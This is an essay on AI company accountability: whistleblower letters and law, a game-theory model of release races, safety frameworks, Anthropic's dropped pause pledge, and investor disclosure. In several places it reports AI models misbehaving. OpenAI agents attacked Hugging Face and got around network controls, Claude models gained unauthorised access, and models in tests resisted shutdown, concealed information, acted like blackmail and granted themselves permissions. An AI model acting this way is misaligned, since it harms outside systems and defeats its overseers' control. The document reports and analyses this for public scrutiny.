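In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. The employees argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

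The signatories wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The clearest result came fifteen months later, with a California law that protects whistleblowers. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects these protections with the concerns that employees of these companies had raised.

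"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger letter and much safer to sign. It appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that they wanted the option of a pause rather than an immediate one.

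The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn figures, in which nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed within a day. Many signed anonymously, even with their employers' approval. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries.

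Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. If experts disagreed this badly about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Zvi defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures, and he is probably right. Because Altman's own company helped to draft the letter, it is weaker evidence of dissent among staff than the 2024 letter, but it makes it much harder for any of these companies to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy.

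Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training, partly in response to the letter. Both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, so the letter may have contributed little to their decisions. International action has been slower. In late November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still urging governments to begin discussing a common framework, according to Business Standard.

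### Resigning

A group of OpenAI staff resigned in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Its founders argue that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones, while critics see one more competitor in the race. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic and was working there when he signed the 2026 letter.

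Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before leaving the industry. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

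His colleagues largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His percentage is a personal judgement that nobody has a method for checking. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because making that plan is his job. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and within days published his own proposals for pacing development while continuing to build.

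Coxon and Amodei disagree mostly about how to respond to the danger. Coxon thinks taking part in AI development makes it worse, while Amodei thinks a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to others. If Amodei is right, a worried researcher does more good by staying.

Coxon's posts had 169 million views by paddo's count, and Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, and neither company stopped training because of it. He also called on other staff to reconsider their work, and a resignation that others followed could have more effect. It could also make things worse, because if the most worried people leave, the staff who read the next alert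 will on average be less worried.

### Talking to the press

The employees whose worries about unreleased models became public in November 2026 kept their jobs and spoke anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees shared these worries. Some thought researchers would find a fix, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. An intermediate proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

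An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model for more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. The attack on Hugging Face showed that Anthropic is right about internal models, so a researcher who objects only to a model's release may be too late.

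Anonymous testimony is hard to assess because readers can't tell whether "many" employees means fifty or five thousand, or what each source had seen. Still, the companies did not deny that there was a debate. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) noted that neither company had said it would stop releasing models. OpenAI announced its stricter requirements on 18 November, six days before the article, so the article can't have caused them. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

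### What the law protects

Casar's proposal would be safer for the employees under some laws than others. The most specific of these laws is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using computing power above a very high threshold. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

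Such an employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules, most of which concern what developers must publish. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

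The employee may report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully block a letter to the Attorney General. If the case reaches court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

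The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to their officers and directors.

A hypothetical researcher tests models for dangerous behaviour at a large Californian developer. She finds that a new model can disable its own monitoring and break into the software that runs power grids, but her managers intend to release it unchanged.

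| What she does | Does SB 53 protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager or uses the anonymous channel | Yes | Managers and internal investigators are on the list of recipients |
| Writes to the Attorney General or a federal agency | Yes, even if she proves to be mistaken | She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real |
| Tells a journalist or posts on X | No | Neither the press nor the public is on the list |
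| Sends her results to an outside evaluator | Probably not | The evaluator is not a public authority |
| Reports that another model gave a few patients wrong drug doses | Probably not | The harm is too small, though general whistleblower law may help if the company broke a law |
| Asks a friend in sales to write to the Attorney General for her | Probably not for the friend | Assessing these risks is not part of the friend's job |
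| Copies the model to a personal drive as proof | Almost certainly not | She may report information, but this looks like theft |

Coxon would probably have fallen outside these rules as well, since he worked on pretraining and made his case on X. The people who spoke to Mills did so without SB 53's protection, whatever their jobs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 extends an older Californian law that protects employees in every industry, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Luskin (2025) welcomed SB 53's secure channel and its requirement to tell staff their rights, but thought the protections as a whole fell short.

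Congress has not passed a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect people who report security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and anyone the company punished for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the draft could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

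European law goes further in protecting people who go to the press. Under the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, a person who reports a breach to the authorities and sees no appropriate action, normally within three months, can go to the press and keep legal protection. If the danger to the public is imminent, the person can go to the press at once. Contractors, former staff and job applicants are also protected. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. The conduct still has to break the law, and it is unclear how much a European rule would help someone fired in San Francisco.

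### Is there a duty to speak?

*Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (De George, 1981) discusses the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Richard De George, an American philosopher, thought engineers may go public if the danger is serious and they have taken their concern up through the company as far as the board. He thought they have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

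Few AI researchers could meet those last two conditions. Their evidence is usually records of internal tests that outsiders can't rerun, and Coxon did not expect to prevent anything by himself. On De George's view, he was free to speak but had no duty to.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report, so a duty that depends on preventing it would hardly ever apply. He argued instead that people must speak out when their own work contributes to a serious wrong and silence would make them complicit. His account suits AI better, because a pretraining researcher makes models more capable every day, whether or not resigning would stop anyone else. But it applies only if the company is doing wrong, which Coxon and Amodei disagree about.

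Duties of confidence weigh against disclosure, and some of them protect the public as well as the company. A researcher who publishes a model's answers to prove that it can help make a pathogen also publishes the instructions. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. In most cases, then, the researcher should tell someone who can act on the details and keep them secret. This is a reason to report to a regulator first and to the public only if the regulator does nothing, which is roughly the European rule. That approach works less well in California, where SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines for breaches but does not expressly let them stop a dangerous release.

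Some people object, with good reason, that a society should not depend on heroes for its safety. A person who speaks up may lose their career while everyone shares the benefit, so we should expect fewer warnings than we need. An individual also sees only part of the picture, as was the case at OpenAI in July, when knowledge was scattered inside the company. But a regulator that hears only from the company will learn only what the company chooses to report, so institutions also need to hear from insiders, and we should aim to make such reports routine.

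Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the regulator will usually impose no penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, most of them about minor problems, and NASA shares the lessons with the whole industry. An anonymous report under SB 53, by contrast, goes to the officers and directors of the company it concerns, so a researcher about to make the same mistake at a rival company may never hear of it.

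## Can companies be trusted to police themselves?

An employee who files an anonymous report under SB 53 relies on the company's directors to act on it. Directors and executives can do more about a dangerous model than anyone else, but they lose money by holding it back. How far the public can trust them depends on what they do when safety and profit conflict.

### Why start with the company?

A developer chooses what to train a model on, when to release it and who may use it. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can also watch for misuse, block an account within minutes or withdraw the model. No regulator can act as quickly. A developer gives up most of this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can then run it. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading,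 Dario Amodei said that avoiding the risks "depends on the choices made by the people building AI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026).

Companies also have the money for safety work. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). No independent evaluator or government testing body has a budget close to that. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't make things up. But customers have little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

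In theory, a company's concern for its reputation fills that gap. Fortune (2026) observed in August that Anthropic's safety policy had appealed to engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. These people decide where to work, what to buy and what to fund, so the incentive is real. According to the same article, airlines stopped calling themselves safe because the word made passengers think of crashes. Airlines can keep quiet about safety because aviation authorities inspect them, whereas an AI developer's reputation for safety depends much more on what it says about itself.

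### Two developers, one decision

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready, and each must choose whether to release it now or wait and test it. The figures are invented, and the unit could be millions or billions of dollars:

- A developer that releases while its rival waits gains 40, and the rival loses 40. If both release, the gains and losses cancel out.
- Each untested release causes an expected harm of 50. Most releases may do no damage and a few may do a great deal, so 50 is the average.
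- The developer pays a share of that harm, *s*, in compensation and fines. Outsiders bear the rest.

If *s* is 0.1, a developer pays 5 of the 50 and leaves outsiders with 45:

| What the two do | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A releases | 35 | −40 | −45 |
| Only B releases | −40 | 35 | −45 |
| Both release | −5 | −5 | −90 |

If B waits, A gets 35 by releasing and nothing by waiting. If B releases, A loses 5 by releasing and 40 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release, leaving each 5 worse off than if both had waited, and outsiders lose 90. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

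Both companies would slightly prefer an agreement to wait, which would save each of them 5 and save outsiders 90. But either could gain 35 by breaking it, so the agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than 35.

The same reasoning works for any value of *s*, the share of the harm a company causes that it must pay for. If the rival waits, releasing is worth 40 − 50*s* and waiting is worth 0. If the rival releases, releasing is worth −50*s* and waiting is worth −40. In both cases, waiting is better only if *s* exceeds 0.8, so a company that had to pay for half of the harm it caused would still release. Liability law is the main way to raise the share that high.

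The model leaves out several things that matter, including reputation. If lost trust from an untested release also reduced the developer's payoff by 10, waiting would become better once *s* passed 0.6. But at *s* = 0.1, the reduction would have to be more than 35 to change anyone's decision. The model also leaves out what users gain from a release, and if they gained enough, a long delay could do the public more harm than good. Real companies face each other repeatedly, so one may hold back in the hope that the other will do the same next time. And some executives would hold back because they don't want to hurt anyone.

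Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that waiting removes the harm, but testing misses some problems. It assumes that harm begins with a release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It also assumes that developers know the harm is 50. A company that sincerely estimated the harm at 10 would release even if it had to pay for all of the damage.

Fortune reported Jacob Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were. If each company thinks this about the others, each has a moral reason to release as well as a commercial one, so the race can continue without greed.

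### What the promises amount to

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft and report the models' limitations. Nine more companies signed later. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking them.

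*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. It scores all 16 companies using only what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

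A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may guard its weights well and sensibly keep the details to itself, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. A high score doesn't prove much either, because the companies wrote the documents. So a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders still couldn't tell in many cases whether the companies had kept their promises.

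Most leading developers have since made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers they test for. For each danger, the developer sets a threshold, a test result showing that a model has become capable of causing it, and lists the safeguards it needs once a model reaches that threshold. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, the developer might have to filter answers about biology and protect the model's weights against professional thieves. A strong framework also commits the developer to stop if it can't provide the safeguards.

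Lawmakers have started to rely on developers' own safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing them, with SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and bills in several other states. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, which is about twelve minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its 2026 rate. It is unclear what would count as a violation.

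The value of a safety framework depends on what it commits the company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For the danger that a model escapes human control, they mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

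Stelling and colleagues accept that nuclear power is a hard standard for such a young industry, so the fairest comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. These scores reflect only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it.

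Many of the frameworks also leave important decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing, and often don't make clear who would decide. Several measure their own risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the whole industry. If one company weakens its safeguards, the others can weaken theirs and still claim to be no worse than their competitors.

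### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger without the required safeguards, even if it had to pause while its competitors carried on. In the game above, this means promising to wait whatever the rival does.

Anthropic had already revised another of its promises. In its 2023 policy, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but had not defined level 4 in the detail it promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy set capability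 thresholds for level 4. It had published the change, but readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, when it announced the third version of its safety policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*. The company now commits only to considering a delay, and only if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. In return, it promised public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

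Anthropic argued in its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he denied that the company had made a U-turn.

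In the game, if A waits while B releases, the harm to outsiders falls from 90 to 45, so a pause by one company does help. It would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if A's absence made B's release more than twice as harmful. This could happen, because a careful company at the frontier may influence what rivals and governments do. But nobody has measured the effect, and a company that makes money if the argument against pausing alone is true is badly placed to judge it.

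The new condition is also weak when two developers are neck and neck. Neither is clearly ahead, so neither has to consider a delay, even though this is when the race is most dangerous. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A pledge to pause is useful for the same reason, since a company makes it before the temptation arrives. In Anthropic's defence, announcing that it no longer meant to keep the pledge was better than leaving it on the website without intending to honour it.

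Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy was inadequate from the start because Anthropic focused on future catastrophes and neglected the ordinary chatbot errors and misuse that already occur.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories, and the organisers later claimed more than 1,000.

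*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors, that it weakened its own policy, and that it lobbied against safety bills. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

The evidence for the first charge is in Anthropic's own share filing, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, complained that Anthropic warns in public and boasts in private, but the boast in the filing was public. A week after the listing, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models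 entirely by itself. HeadTopics' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies he wants humans to surrender free will* points out that he didn't say where the limit should be. He was answering other critics, but his post narrows the dispute. Anthropic could consistently use Claude to speed up its researchers and oppose letting it replace them. Without a stated limit, though, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to moving from one to the other.

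Anthropic admits the change behind the second charge and disputes only what it means. The Center's third charge is that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as well as bills in New York and Congress. This charge is the weakest as stated, because the company's record is mixed. Exame reports that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 a year later. The Center responds that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists rules that would constrain it.

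Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. Others did, including some who do not support the company. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly published models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement's wording too strong to sign. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, questioned the motives of some signatories. Guillaume Verdon, for example, wants AI to develop as fast as possible and seems to worry mainly that Anthropic will use safety rules to hold competitors back. Dossier's hostile column *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accused the organisations behind the statement of wanting control of AI for themselves. None of this shows that the charges against Anthropic are false, but so broad an alliance could agree on little beyond its dislike of the company, and the signatories did not ask investors to do anything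 specific.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that several AI safety groups agreed in private but were afraid of losing funding or goodwill if they signed. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't check this. The claim is plausible, though, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and much of the money is likely to reach AI safety organisations, according to the Center's *AISN #86*. If so, some of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic have a financial reason to hold back.

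In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), another signatory, isn't certain it is wrong to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to end the race. This seems the right test for Anthropic, because its case for dropping the pledge depends on the race being beyond its control.

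### Stopping when it costs money

In the second half of 2026 both companies held back more than the game predicts. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI stopped much more in September, according to the Press Trust of India. After an agent in a training run got around network controls and questioned an outside chatbot, the company suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned next flagship model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

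Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Most of these pauses followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company. Customers and politicians were then watching, so a second failure would harm the company much more than the first. In the game's terms, the incident had raised *s*, so even a selfish company might stop. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of real restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. But few businesses would want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve it.

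In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts said the companies were using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight when they needed new capital. An OpenAI spokeswoman pointed to the company's training pause and said safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, and will decide when it is confident enough to resume.

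In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June as it came in, whereas METR and Redwood Research arrived only after the damage was done.

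As of early October, each company had pledged to embed evaluators but had not yet done so. The value of the pledge will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can examine models that are still in training, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company must stop if they object. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss for an unwelcome finding would be hardly more independent than an employee.

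The other two steps are harder because no company can take them alone. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the industry needed a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace releases. The word "lawful" matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic's idea of a pause, like the agreement to wait in the game, depends on several parties stopping together and on a way to catch cheating. Here the parties are laboratories in several countries, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

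By Soares's test, Anthropic should be pushing hard for a law to make such an agreement possible. In October someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new that it was still working out whether and how to put them into law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers take a draft bill as a statement of what a company is asking for. Cimino's explanation is reasonable for a proposal a few weeks old, but it will get weaker with time.

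### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and give a committee of the board responsibility for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

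Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, suit each company's role, and be verifiable by the public. An external auditor could improve verification, since nobody had that job in 2023. But the accord seems no better than its predecessor at matching promises to roles, because its commitments are much the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for the companies that train frontier models on them.

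An auditor also helps only if a bad report has consequences. A company's accountants can refuse to approve its accounts, and investors and regulators will notice. But if an AI auditor finds that a developer's controls don't work, the accord gives nobody the power to make the developer fix them. A company could ignore its auditor or leave the accord without breaking the law.

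## What are investors entitled to know?

A company that sells shares to the American public has much stricter duties than those in the White House accord. It must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, the document written for buyers. If the S-1 contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

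Investors have a claim to this information because they bear the loss if the company fails and they can't see for themselves how it is run. Disclosure also helps honest sellers, as the economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. An investor who can't tell a careful AI developer from a reckless one likewise has no reason to pay more for the careful one. Good disclosure could lead investors to reward care, but only where carelessness would cost shareholders money.

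### What counts as material

American law focuses on giving investors the material facts about a company, not every fact. The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder complained that TSC had left out facts about a buyer's influence over the company when it asked shareholders to approve a sale. The lower court had counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important, but the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would*. It worried that companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

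That test is hard to apply to events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that the buyer eventually paid. The company argued that talks which might fail were not material. The Court said that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be large enough.

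Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of what the press expected for Anthropic, and there is a 1% chance that an accident will halve its value. The expected loss is $7.5 billion, more than Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025, although the expected loss on $1,000 of shares is only $5. The Court set no threshold, but a reasonable investor would probably want to know about this risk. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $75 million, and a lawyer could reasonably leave the risk out. Nobody can yet measure the chance of a serious AI accident well enough to say which of these figures is closer.

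Whether an incident is material also depends on the size of the company. The $1 billion of damage that can make an incident catastrophic under SB 53 is about 0.07% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. That damage might not be material on its own, but the incident could be if it led to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers.

### The most a shareholder can lose

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares and no more. Here is how three events would count for the same company, if each had a 1% chance of happening:

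| Event | Expected loss to shareholders | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A scandal halves the share price | $7.5 billion | Little or nothing |
| An accident does $10 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company | $15 billion | Up to $100 billion |
| Everyone dies | $15 billion | $80 trillion, if we count each life as $1 million |

The figure of $1 million per life is deliberately low, since American transport officials use more than $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Even at $1 million, the shareholders' sum for extinction is less than a five-thousandth of the public's, and it is only twice the shareholders' sum for a scandal.

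Even $15 billion overstates how much extinction should matter to someone choosing between investments. If everyone dies, government bonds and cash are worthless too, so the risk is no reason to prefer them to the company's shares. Each purchase might add a tiny amount to the risk by helping to fund the company, but almost all of that harm would fall on people other than the buyer. A rational investor could therefore believe the worst warnings about AI and still buy. Most shareholders would care about extinction for other reasons, but the materiality test concerns them as investors.

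Accountants call this approach single materiality, because it counts only what could affect the company's finances. Double materiality also counts the company's effects on other people and the environment. If a factory poisons a river, the harm to people downstream is worth reporting under double materiality even if it never costs the company anything, but under single materiality only if the company may face fines or lose customers. The European Union adopted double materiality in its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting, but has since agreed to exempt most of the companies the directive would have covered.

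Under American rules, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If Hugging Face had been a listed company in July, it might have had to report the break-in. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to consider whether to report what its agents did to its own software, but not the damage to Hugging Face, unless that damage was likely to cost OpenAI enough to matter to its shareholders.

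### Anthropic's prospectus

A company's S-1 filing must include a section called risk factors, which lists the main things that could harm an investment. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The press obtained a copy in September, and Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News).

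Anthropic's best-known warning is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) gives the whole sentence, which is more cautious than the headlines. Anthropic attributes the concern to its own people and to outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry, and says the risks could arise if safeguards, oversight and security are inadequate.

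Elsewhere Anthropic says that in testing its own models have tried to resist being shut down, concealed information and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, the company also disclosed that models had been seen getting around restrictions on their network access and giving themselves permissions they had not been granted.

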